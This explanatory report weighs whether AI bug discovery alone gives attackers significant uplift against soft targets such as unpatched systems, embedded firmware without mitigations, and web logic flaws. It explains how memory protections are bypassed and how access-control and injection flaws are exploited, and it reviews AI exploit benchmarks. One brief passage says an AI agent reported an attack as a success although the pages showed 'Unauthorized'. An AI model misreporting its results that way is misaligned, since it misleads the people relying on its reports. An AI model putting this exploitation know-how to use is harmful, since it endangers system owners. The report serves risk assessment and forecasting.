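# Do soft targets make bug discovery alone enough for AI cyber uplift?

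## Vulnerabilities, exploits, mitigations and what makes a target soft

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that could let someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records or take over the machine. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a particular effect, such as running the attacker's own code. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits take different skills, and the research group Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that an attack needs both.

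AI systems became good at finding vulnerabilities before they became good at exploiting them. Anthropic described this gap in March 2026 after testing its Claude model on the Firefox browser. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's newest model could do both across many well-protected systems by September, though OpenAI planned to restrict access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Attackers with weaker models may still find vulnerabilities more easily than they can exploit them.

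Some people think bug discovery alone makes attackers much more dangerous, because so many of the systems they attack are soft targets, which an attacker can break into without defeating modern protections. Others think the change worth forecasting is the ability to defeat hardened targets, which are fully patched systems with current protections switched on and, in some cases, people or software watching for intruders.

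### How a bug becomes an attack

Security teams often describe an attack as a chain of stages. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used that chain in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) to work out where AI might make attacks cheaper. Dividing the early stages more finely helps in a dispute about bug discovery.

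Suppose an attacker targets a program that opens image files. The attacker first has to find a flaw, either by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding the program large amounts of invalid or random data until something breaks. For example, the program might copy the amount of data specified in the file without checking that it fits. The attacker then has to trigger the flaw with an image that makes the program run the faulty lines. This usually crashes the program, and the image is now a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw is real and reachable. The image becomes an exploit only when the attacker reworks it to take control of the program, so that the program carries out the attacker's instructions instead of crashing.

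The attacker still has to deliver the exploit. They need to learn who runs the program, then get one of those people to open the file or get it to a server that processes images automatically. Once the code runs, the attacker has whatever permissions the image program had, which may be few. They then look for passwords and move to more valuable machines, while keeping a foothold and avoiding notice. The last step is to demand a ransom, steal data or halt a production line.

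*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) lists finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection among the tasks that remain once an attacker has an exploit. Attackers can also get in without using a bug, by stealing a password or persuading an employee to hand one over.

Rodriguez's group at DeepMind looked for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that significantly hinder the attacker, because they reasoned that AI matters most where it makes those stages easier. Much of the disagreement over bug discovery is about which stage is the bottleneck, and that depends on the target.

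### Why a crash is not yet control

The flaw in the image program is a memory-corruption bug, which means that input can make the program overwrite or misread its memory. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in five countries, compares such bugs to asking for item 11 from a list of ten and getting something from another list. About 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft disclosed between 2006 and 2018 were of this kind.

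A crash shows that the input damaged something, but not that the attacker can choose what to damage or what to put in its place. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write more generally that a proof of concept establishes that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not whether anyone could use it to do harm. Xiao and colleagues still count producing a proof of concept among the hardest steps toward an exploit, because whoever has one has located the bug and can trigger it on demand.

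What lies between the crash and control is easiest to see in Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, a test of AI systems on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. They split exploitation into 16 separately checked abilities, grouped in five tiers:

1. The input reaches the faulty code.
2. It makes the vulnerable version misbehave where the repaired version does not.
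3. It lets the attacker read and write chosen memory, but only inside a fenced-off area of the engine.
4. It lets the attacker learn where things sit in memory, and read and write outside the fence.
5. It lets the attacker redirect the program and run code of their own.

A crashing input gets as far as tier two. Much of the difficulty of getting further comes from mitigations, which are protections that engineers build in to make a bug hard to use even though the bug remains.

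An early mitigation marks the parts of memory that hold data so that the processor will not run them as code. This stopped attackers from running code they had sent in as data, so they began chaining together fragments of code already in the program.

Memory randomisation makes exploits harder to build by putting a program's parts at different addresses each time it runs, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is. Without it, an exploit that works on one copy of a program works on every copy. Attackers can get around randomisation if they can make the program leak an address, which reveals the layout. CISA describes such bypasses as common.

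A stack canary is a secret value that protects the address where a program resumes after a function call. The program stores them side by side on the stack, a working area of memory, and an attacker who overwrites the address decides what runs next. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) explains that an overflow that reaches the address normally overwrites the canary too, and that the program shuts itself down when it detects the change. The attacker then causes a crash instead of taking control. An attacker who can read the canary first can put it back, so leaks defeat canaries as well.

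Control-flow integrity restricts where a program can jump when it looks up the destination while running. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) describes a strict form, in which a call can land only at the start of a function of the matching type, even if memory has been corrupted. An attacker can still choose among the legitimate destinations, and real attacks have bypassed weaker forms.

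A sandbox limits the damage when other protections fail. It confines the part of the program that handles untrusted data and restricts which files, memory and network connections that part can touch. An attacker who takes over the confined part usually needs another bug to break out. V8 has its own sandbox, the fence in the list above. According to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), it replaces direct memory addresses with entries in a bounded table, so a corrupted object does not immediately give an attacker access to the rest of memory.

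Attackers can get past each of these protections, but together they make exploitation harder. An attacker might need one bug to corrupt memory, another to learn the layout and a third to leave the sandbox, all working together reliably. Many systems take much less to exploit. Erlingsson reviewed the strongest protections, including control-flow integrity, and found that some major platforms used them at scale, but that they were "the exception, not the rule" across software written in C and C++, the languages where memory corruption mostly occurs.

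### Three ways to need no bypass

People call a target soft for three different reasons and often run them together.

Security people call a bug an N-day when a fix exists but has not been installed, and a zero-day when the software's maker does not yet know about it and so cannot have fixed it. The patch gap, which is the time between a fix becoming visible and its arrival on a given machine, can be long. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit unpatched machines 59 days after Microsoft released its patch. But an unpatched system still has other defences. An out-of-date browser, for example, still randomises its memory and runs web pages in a sandbox. When Anthropic had Claude write exploits for Firefox, the few that worked did so only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other security features, which would have stopped them in the real browser. An unpatched browser is therefore soft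 only for an attacker who can get an exploit that already gets past the mitigations.

Other systems have few mitigations or none. For example, marking memory as non-executable requires processor support that simple devices may lack. A connected sensor could run its maker's newest software, with every known bug fixed, and still be open to a decades-old exploitation technique once someone finds a new bug.

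Memory protections do not address some kinds of bug. An online shop's server might be up to date and have every mitigation described above, but its web application might check only that a visitor has logged in, not that the invoice on the screen belongs to that visitor. Any customer could then read any other customer's invoices. This is a logic flaw, a mistake in what the program permits. It does not corrupt memory, so randomisation, canaries and control-flow integrity do not prevent it. A sandbox can limit how far the damage spreads, but it cannot block access to the invoices because the application needs them to work. Erlingsson, who is optimistic about mitigations, accepts that logic defects and misconfiguration can defeat even the strong combination he recommends.

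A forgotten home router might be soft in all three ways at once, and each way needs a different remedy. Installing an update closes the patch gap, but it will not give a cheap processor a feature it lacks or repair a missing permission check that nobody has noticed. The three kinds of softness also leave different work for AI. With an N-day, somebody has already found the bug, so any help from AI has to come at another stage, such as working out from the patch what the bug was.

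### The two arguments

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, supplies much of the material for the soft-target view. Schneier expects software in connected devices and industrial equipment to be particularly vulnerable, and attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably patch them. (The same essay calls the exploitation part "critical", so it is not a pure case.) Set out in steps, the soft-target argument runs:

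1. Attackers can do serious harm through systems that are unpatched, that lack mitigations, or that have flaws mitigations do not cover.
2. On such a system, an attacker who knows of a suitable bug has little difficult technical work left to do.
3. AI finds suitable bugs faster and more cheaply than attackers could find them without it.
4. So AI bug discovery is **sufficient** for significant cyber **uplift**, even if AI cannot defeat modern mitigations.

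The opposing argument has an institutional relative in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Its highest cyber threshold, Critical, refers to hardened systems in both of its alternative conditions. The framework also tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning outcomes that people could not bring about in the same way, at the same scale and cost, without frontier AI. The argument runs:

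1. Uplift is the difference AI makes, so harm that attackers would have done anyway does not count towards it.
2. Attackers already have more soft targets and known bugs than they can use, so further bugs in soft targets add little to what they achieve.
3. The serious harms still out of attackers' reach lie behind hardened targets, where a bug without a bypass gives them little more than a crash.
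4. So AI bug discovery is not **sufficient** for significant cyber **uplift**, and forecasts should track the ability to defeat hardened targets.

The first two premises of the soft-target argument are compatible with every premise of its rival, but the two conclusions conflict because of the two words in bold.

Both sides agree that robbing a hospital takes more than a bug, since somebody has to deliver the exploit and find their way around the network. They differ on what "enough" means. In the soft-target argument, bug discovery is enough if ordinary attackers can already manage the remaining stages. In the opposing argument, it is enough only if supplying bugs, and nothing else, would noticeably increase what attackers achieve overall. Discovery can meet the first standard without meeting the second, because a new bug may be all an ordinary attacker needs to get into a network and still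 make no difference if attackers already have plenty of other easy ways in.

For both arguments, uplift has to mean how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Researchers often measure something narrower. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift in safety research as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. A typical uplift study gives a model to one group, withholds it from another and compares how well they do. A gain in such a study leads to harm only if attackers would use the added capability and would not have done as well some other way.

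*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (an attack is more likely to succeed), volume uplift (attackers launch more attacks) and target uplift (attackers can go after larger, more valuable and better-defended victims), all relative to a baseline with little or no AI. New bugs in cheap devices could produce a lot of volume uplift without any target uplift.

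This is a practical problem for forecasters. Suppose that next year criminals use AI-found bugs to take over three times as many home routers as they otherwise would have, but nobody uses AI to break into a fully patched phone. Two judges could read this evidence correctly and still disagree about whether AI has provided significant cyber uplift, with one resolving the question yes because of the routers and the other resolving it no because of the phones.

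Thresholds already in use are loose in the same way. A model reaches OpenAI's High level, one step below Critical, if it removes obstacles that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do this by carrying out entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by both finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically. OpenAI names no targets for the second condition, so a flaw in an abandoned router might qualify, though discovery without exploitation would not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises another developer's cyber threshold on related grounds: the threshold depends on whether a model gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" in finding and exploiting high-value vulnerabilities, but the developer never specifies how much uplift is material.

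## Web logic flaws and injection bugs, where finding the bug is most of the attack

An attacker who finds a missing permission check, like the one that exposed other customers' invoices in the earlier example, has little left to do. The same is often true of injection bugs, in which a program treats a visitor's input as an instruction. The soft-target argument claims that an attacker who knows of a suitable bug has little difficult technical work left, and these two kinds of bug are the strongest support for that claim.

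### How the bugs work

Authentication establishes who a website's visitor is, usually with a password and sometimes with a second factor such as a code from their phone. Authorisation determines what that visitor may do. An authentication bypass gets a visitor past the login without proper proof of identity. For example, a site might skip the login for any request labelled as coming from the company's own network, even though anyone can add the label. A missing permission check is a failure of authorisation.

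Most web applications keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose an application builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box. In SQL injection, the visitor types text that the database treats as part of the query, which changes what it returns. Command injection exploits the same mistake in applications that paste a visitor's text into an operating system command, and it can let the visitor run programs on the server. In path traversal, a site that should only hand out files from its downloads folder might accept a file name that leads out of that folder, to a file of passwords or settings.

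Exploiting these bugs does not require corrupting memory, so memory protections do not stop it. Marking data as non-executable, for example, does not prevent command injection, because the server runs a legitimate program built to carry out commands. An attacker can therefore go straight from the bug to running commands, without the intermediate steps that Lee and Brumley measured in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

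### When finding the bug is also using it

Suppose a customer logs in to a shop's website, opens an invoice at an address ending in 1041, and changes the number to 1042. If the shop forgot to check who owns each invoice, the page shows a stranger's name, address and purchases. The customer has found and exploited the vulnerability in a single request. They don't have to turn a crash into a working exploit, and they can read the other invoices by trying more numbers.

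*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example to explain why such flaws are hard to find in source code. In an injection bug, a visitor's input reaches a database query without being made safe. This pattern is similar in every application, so a scanner can look for it with one set of rules. But the invoice code is a bug only because this shop's invoices are private. The same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares all the invoices, so a scanner cannot identify the bug with a general rule.

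Finding a bug is enough to exploit it only when the attacker can guess or look up whatever else the request needs. Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete projects that belonged to other organisations. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix that adds one condition to one line of code. But an attacker also needed the project's identifier, and would have needed another flaw to learn a stranger's. The log-management program Graylog was easier to attack. An ordinary user could create an access token for an administrator's account, and *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the identifier needed for this was public.

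### How much attackers rely on these bugs

Broken access control, the category that includes missing permission checks, ranks first in the 2025 list of web application risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In November 2025, according to Duarte and colleagues, such a flaw in OpenReview, the peer-review site used by many machine-learning conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

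OWASP's list ranks risks rather than counting attacks. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a better guide to what attackers use, because CISA adds a vulnerability once it has reliable evidence of an attack, according to *SoK*, a survey of AI's effects on vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). But the catalogue has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. It counts each vulnerability once, however many victims attackers used it against. It also includes only flaws that have an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, and a flaw in one shop's own website would not normally get one. Dividing the catalogue by type of bug would therefore tend to undercount flaws in custom-built sites, and the share of all attacks that depends on logic flaws and injection remains uncertain.

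### From BountyBench to current models

BountyBench, by Zhang and colleagues, tested finding and exploiting flaws separately. It contains 40 flaws that organisations had paid people to report, in 25 open-source systems that include web applications and code libraries. In the Detect task, an AI agent received the code and had to find a flaw and write an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version and failed on a repaired one. In the Exploit task, the agent also received a description of the flaw and had to produce a specified effect. In the Patch task, it had to repair the flaw. Each agent had up to three attempts.

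| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
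| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

Every agent did far worse at Detect than at Exploit. Detect also required a working exploit, so the difference shows how much it helped to be told about the bug. Finding the bug was the bottleneck for these agents, but even the best one failed about a third of the Exploit tasks despite being given a description of the flaw.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could attack web applications with 40 critical vulnerabilities published in May and June 2024. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the paper reports a success rate of up to 13 percent. One agent made several failed attempts on a payroll system before it tried the login form, which had an injection bug. The request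 that revealed the bug also logged the agent in as administrator.

Scores on CVE-Bench then rose quickly. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, lists a published result of 25 percent from February 2026. In the same month OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on 34 of the 40 tasks, without the source code or a description of the bug. OpenAI used the original version of the benchmark, and auditors had found some of its checks too generous. One check counted an injection attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. The vulnerabilities had also been public since 2024, so a newer model might recognise them.

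Yang and colleagues designed their test to prevent that kind of recognition. They took 132 real vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2025 and March 2026, each of which let an attacker break a rule specific to the application, and removed product names and other identifying details. An agent succeeded only if it caused the forbidden effect, such as obtaining a token for someone else's account, so the test covered finding and using the flaw together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 23 percent of attempts. It succeeded in 20 percent with only the running application and 27 percent when it could also read the source code. GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, reached 17 percent overall.

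The agents' failures also suggest that discovery was the harder part. In 35 percent of failed attempts, the agent did not work out which users should have access to what. In another 24 percent, it could not complete a test, for instance because it lost track of the accounts it needed. Agents sometimes read the vulnerable code but didn't test it. Kimi K2.6, for example, read code in the automation tool n8n that would stop a job without checking who owned it, but never tried to stop another user's job.

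Attackers could do better than these scores suggest. Yang and colleagues gave credit only for the chosen flaw in each application, but an attacker could use any useful flaw. In one case, GPT-5.4 reported four other genuine defects and was still marked as failing. Attackers also usually know what software they are attacking. When the researchers restored the product names for 20 of the vulnerabilities, the success rate rose from 21 to 41 percent, although some of that gain came from models recalling past flaws in the same products. Each attempt was also limited to 20 minutes and $5, so an attacker could afford to try many applications.

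However, more time and money did not help much with the hardest cases. The researchers chose ten vulnerabilities that had defeated the agents in the main test and allowed an hour and $50 for each attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not in the main test, succeeded in 4 of its 20 attempts. Safeguards blocked all 20 attempts with GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how well that model would have done.

A systematic search method can help a model more than extra time. Duarte and colleagues collected 30 access-control flaws published in 2025 or later. Two conventional scanners found none of them, and an AI agent exploring the code on its own found 3. The same model found 19 when the researchers' system, ABSENTIA, directed its search. ABSENTIA has the model list the requests an application accepts, work out what each should allow, and look for a request that breaks that rule. The researchers built it for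 developers checking their own code and tested only detection, but attackers could search open-source software in a similar way.

AI probably helps attackers less with injection bugs, because other tools already find and exploit many of them. Two specialised tools did better than ABSENTIA on a set of injection bugs in Java. In CVE-Bench, one team of agents relied heavily on sqlmap, a public program that confirms SQL injection bugs and extracts data through them. An attacker without AI can use sqlmap too, but has no comparable tool for working out which invoices a customer should be able to see.

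Logic flaws can also open up well-protected devices. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a zero-day that the model found in several current phones from a major manufacturer, including fully updated ones. It let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra later found that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date mobile device could also change or delete them. Both attacks required an app on the device, and the effects Irregular describes were limited to files and messages. Still, they count against the claim that a bug in a hardened target gives an attacker little more than a crash. That claim is about memory corruption, and a device with every current mitigation can still lack a permission check.

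### A criminal zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes the first time the group had seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Established cybercriminals were planning together to attack many systems at once. One of their exploits was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. Google helped the tool's maker deal with the vulnerability and thinks its discovery of the plan may have prevented the attack.

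The cause was a logic flaw. A developer had written an exception into the code that trusted something it should not have, which contradicted the tool's requirement for a second factor. Google argues that conventional scanners and fuzzers are poorly suited to finding such mistakes because the code appears to work correctly. A language model can compare what the developer was trying to enforce with the exceptions in the code. Google adds that leading models still struggle with the complicated permission rules of large organisations, which fits the failures Yang and colleagues observed.

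Google had "high confidence", based on the exploit script, that an AI model had helped discover the vulnerability and turn it into an exploit. The script was full of explanatory comments like those in teaching material, and it had detailed help menus, a tidy, textbook layout, and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google did not believe the model was its own Gemini.

These clues are better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the bug. A criminal who found the flaw by reading the code could have asked a model to write the exploit, and the script might have looked much the same. Judging uplift also requires knowing whether the group would have found the flaw without AI, which this case doesn't establish.

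The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which is supposed to make a stolen password useless, but it still required a valid username and password. It was therefore valuable mainly to people who had passwords for the tool or could get them. The criminals had no memory protections to defeat, but they also had to find servers that ran the tool and, once inside, do something profitable with their access.

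### What is left to do after discovery

An attacker has to be able to send requests to the vulnerable application, and many flaws also require an account. Anyone can register with an online shop, but an accounting system on a company's internal network is out of reach until the attacker gets into that network. If many organisations use the vulnerable software, the attacker has to work out which ones. AI can help with this too. In an example from OpenAI, its GPT-5.5-Cyber model started from a known web vulnerability and built a tool to list an organisation's servers, identify those likely to run the affected software, try the exploit and record the results. The model then used the tool to break into a test server.

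Some of the flaws that AI systems report are not real. A separate AI check confirmed only 51 percent of ABSENTIA's findings. Lbath and colleagues report a higher rate for XBOW, an AI agent that submitted bugs to companies through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. By about June 2025, the companies had judged 72 percent of its 886 closed reports genuine. False reports are a bigger burden for developers than for attackers, because a developer has to investigate each one. An attacker can often test a flaw by sending a request and seeing whether private data comes back, although repeated failures on a live site may alert its owner. Some agents also misjudge the result. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax M2.5 counted a series of responses as successes even though the pages showed an "Unauthorized" error.

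Many sites use a web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks. A firewall can often recognise an injection attempt, because the request contains pieces of a database query or system command. If an attacker instead changes the invoice number in a request from 1041 to 1042 to see another customer's invoice, the new request looks as ordinary as the old one. *BACGUARD* (2026) states that its filter for broken access control needs information about who owns what to detect this kind of flaw effectively. A firewall that only looks for suspicious text doesn't have that information.

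Website bugs can be fixed very quickly. When a shop fixes its invoice page, it protects all its customers at once, without their having to install anything. An attacker who has found a bug in a single company's site can therefore lose it overnight. Defenders lose this advantage when thousands of organisations run their own copies of the software, as with the administration tool in Google's case, because each organisation has to update. Once a fix is public, attackers can also use automated tools to search for copies that are still vulnerable.

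A quick repair also depends on someone noticing the bug and acting on it. By June 2025, XBOW had submitted 1,060 reports, and companies had fixed 130 of the bugs. Repairing a bug does not recover data that has already leaked. After the OpenReview breach, the conference organisers restored the review scores from before the leak and assigned a new area chair to every paper, but they could not make the reviewers anonymous again.

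Finally, an attacker who gains access to someone else's data still has to make money from it. They might sell the data, demand payment for not publishing it, or use the access to reach something more valuable, and they don't have to do all of this themselves. Google describes a criminal group called TeamPCP that tampered with widely used software packages in early 2026, stole the keys to companies' cloud accounts, and made money from the keys through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. Someone who got in through a web flaw could look for similar partners, which makes it more plausible that ordinary attackers can manage the later stages once they have a way in.

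## Legacy systems and connected devices that lack mitigations

Many routers, security cameras, industrial controllers and old servers lack memory protections, which makes memory-corruption bugs in them easier to exploit. Attackers can easily exploit a missing permission check even on systems with those protections, because the protections do not cover it.

### From crash to control

Most of these are embedded systems, meaning computers built into a product that does a specific job, and run built-in software called firmware. According to *Internet of Pwnable Things* (Wetzels, 2017), an attacker often needs two or three more bugs to turn a simple overflow into control of a modern desktop or server. On a device with no mitigations, the attacker can skip most of that work.

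| Protection | What an attacker does on a modern desktop or server | What an attacker does on a device without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | Leaks the secret value, or corrupts something it does not guard | Overwrites the return address directly |
| Memory randomisation | Finds a bug that leaks an address | Looks up the address in a copy of the firmware |
| Non-executable memory | Chains together fragments of the program's own code | Sends in code and runs it |
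| Sandbox | Finds another bug to break out | Has whatever access the program has |

The last row matters a great deal on small devices, where the program that serves the settings page often runs with full administrator rights. An attacker who takes over that program controls the whole device.

Expensive equipment can be just as exposed. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the Equation Group, which Wetzels describes as probably state-sponsored. The tools included exploits for firewalls used in very sensitive networks, and none of these exploits had to bypass a mitigation.

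Some devices cannot support the usual protections. Wetzels surveyed 51 families of embedded processors and found that about 41 percent had neither of the hardware units that enforce rules about memory access. Canaries need unpredictable numbers, but only 42 percent of the 36 embedded operating systems in the survey had a secure way to generate them. Desktop computers gather randomness from sources like mouse movements and disk activity, but many embedded devices have neither a mouse nor a disk. *Challenges in Designing Exploit Mitigations for Deeply Embedded Systems*, a 2020 study of 42 embedded operating systems, found almost no mitigations in the simpler ones.

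Developers can also think they have a protection when they don't. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) describes a team in a security competition that switched on a protection for its microcontroller. The setting had no effect on that type of firmware, and the compiler gave no warning.

### Measurements of device firmware

Many devices could run these protections but don't. Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (*Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, 2022) studied devices that run Linux, whose hardware is usually capable enough. They downloaded 18,020 firmware images from 38 suppliers, unpacked 10,685 of them, and checked nearly three million program files for standard mitigations. For comparison, they also checked 34,000 files from Debian, a widely used version of Linux for ordinary computers.

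*Rough Around the Edges*, by the security company Forescout, examines a newer but much smaller sample, consisting of the latest firmware available in January 2024 for five cellular routers. Such routers connect equipment such as electrical substations to the internet.

| Mitigation | Device files, Yu and colleagues | Debian files, Yu and colleagues | Five routers, Forescout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 85.3% | 31% |
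| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 99.7% | 65% |
| Built to allow randomisation | 11.6% | 94.0% | 75% |
| Read-only table of function addresses | 18.3% | 98.1% | 41% |

The average for canaries overstates how often most manufacturers use them. More than half of the files came from Synology and QNAP, which make network storage devices and used canaries fairly often. Without those two companies, the share of files with canaries falls to 3.3 percent.

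The kernel, the core of the operating system, had even less protection. Yu and colleagues found canaries in 159 of 2,831 kernels and address randomisation in none of 2,062. The kernels were on average more than five years old when manufacturers built them into devices, and most predated these protections.

One mitigation, the non-executable stack, did spread. Almost no program files in firmware from before 2010 had it, but nearly all of those in the newest firmware did. An attacker who finds an overflow in a newer router may therefore have to reuse the program's own code, though that is much easier without address randomisation.

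Yu and colleagues trace the missing protections partly to old build tools and reused program files. The average program file appeared in 11 firmware images, so a file built without canaries could end up in many products. Performance may also be a factor, since the mitigations together slowed programs by about 11 percent on a small test computer.

Firmware updates rarely added mitigations. The researchers followed 279,000 program files through successive versions, and for each mitigation, more than 99 percent of the files showed no change. An earlier study by the testing group CITL, summarised in Schneier's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices*, found that updates removed protections more often than they added them.

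These percentages are shares of software files, not of devices in use, so a model that sold millions counts no more than one that hardly sold. The newest firmware in the large study dates from 2021, and Forescout's five routers are too few to show whether the industry has improved since then.

### Devices that no longer get fixes

A bug in a device can remain useful to attackers for years, while a new bug in a website may last only until the site's owner notices it. Wetzels explains that some industrial equipment can't be switched off for an update, some needs a new safety certification whenever its code changes, and some stays in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it.

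In February 2026 CISA ordered US civilian federal agencies to deal with unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, which sit at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer looks for software defects or releases fixes. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, agencies had three months to inventory the devices on CISA's list and a year to replace those already past their support dates, with a further deadline at 18 months. In 2025, during a hacking campaign, CISA had told agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls.

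The 2026 order does not bind companies, households or state governments, although CISA encourages other organisations to follow it. CISA's fact sheet gives no estimate of how many unsupported devices are in use.

An unsupported device may still have mitigations. AI bug discovery could do the most damage on devices that have neither support nor mitigations, where a new bug is easy to exploit and nobody will patch it.

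### The FreeBSD exploit

The best-documented test of AI on a target with weak mitigations involves FreeBSD, a free operating system used on servers and storage equipment. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old overflow in the FreeBSD kernel code that checks who is connecting to a file server. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then wrote an exploit that gave an outsider full control of the server, and that no human helped after the initial request.

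Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* records that the company reported the bug on March 19 and FreeBSD released a patch six days later. On March 29, the security firm Calif asked an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write an exploit based on the public warning. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that the model produced one in about eight hours, with guidance from a person.

Neither model had to defeat a canary or kernel randomisation. FreeBSD built its kernel with a setting that adds canaries only to functions containing a certain type of array, and the vulnerable function used a different type. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at the same addresses every time. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the mitigations that normally stop such an overflow happened not to apply.

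Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) object in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that exploiting FreeBSD therefore required little beyond a working bug, and that a hardened Linux kernel is harder to exploit. When they used Opus 4.6 to exploit a Linux bug, the model failed for two days to get around one of the kernel's checks, and a human expert then found a way past it. Calif also concedes that FreeBSD was easier than modern Linux would have been.

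Anthropic's own results support the objection. Mythos Preview found many bugs in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. It did write exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it, sometimes by combining up to four bugs.

A protection can greatly change what an attacker can do with the same FreeBSD bug. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes a test of the bug on CHERI, a processor design that limits which memory a program can touch. The overflow crashed the machine before corrupting any memory, so an attacker could force a restart but not take control.

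The objection is a good reason not to treat the FreeBSD exploit as evidence that AI can defeat hardened targets. But it supports the soft-target argument, which concerns systems that lack protections. Opus 4.6 wrote a working FreeBSD exploit with some guidance, but in Anthropic's tests on bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

The case gives less support to the claim that finding the bug is enough. Claude still had to make part of the kernel's memory executable, split its code across 14 messages because it did not fit in one, keep the server running between them, and work out why its first attempts crashed. Calif's staff sent more than 40 prompts, one of which told the model to study an earlier exploit. An unskilled attacker with only a description of the bug would have needed a model that could also do this work. For memory corruption,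 then, an attacker faces fewer obstacles when mitigations are missing but still has substantial programming to do.

The bug affected only servers that had loaded an optional module, and the attacker also needed network access to the file service. Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three*, from August 2026, describes three more AI-written exploits with a similar limitation. They attack a connection between paired storage controllers that should run only on a private network. FreeBSD's maintainers added a warning to the manual instead of redesigning the feature, so the exploits still work against anyone who exposes that connection.

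### Forescout's tests of AI models

Forescout has twice tested whether AI could help inexperienced attackers find and exploit bugs. In the first round, in 2025, it tried 50 models and found that 55 percent failed at basic vulnerability research and 93 percent at exploit development. Only three models contributed to a reliable exploit, and a researcher had to guide them through it.

In 2026 Forescout repeated the tests with eight newer models. In two tasks, the models had to find a particular flaw in a short piece of code. In the other two, they had to write working exploits for small practice programs, one with a simple overflow and one that required the attacker to learn an address first. This time the models worked as agents, running commands and correcting their own mistakes.

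All eight models found the flaws in both practice programs. Four wrote an exploit for the first program, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also wrote one for the second. GPT-5.3-Codex refused both exploit tasks. The other three models could only crash the first program, even though it was deliberately simple.

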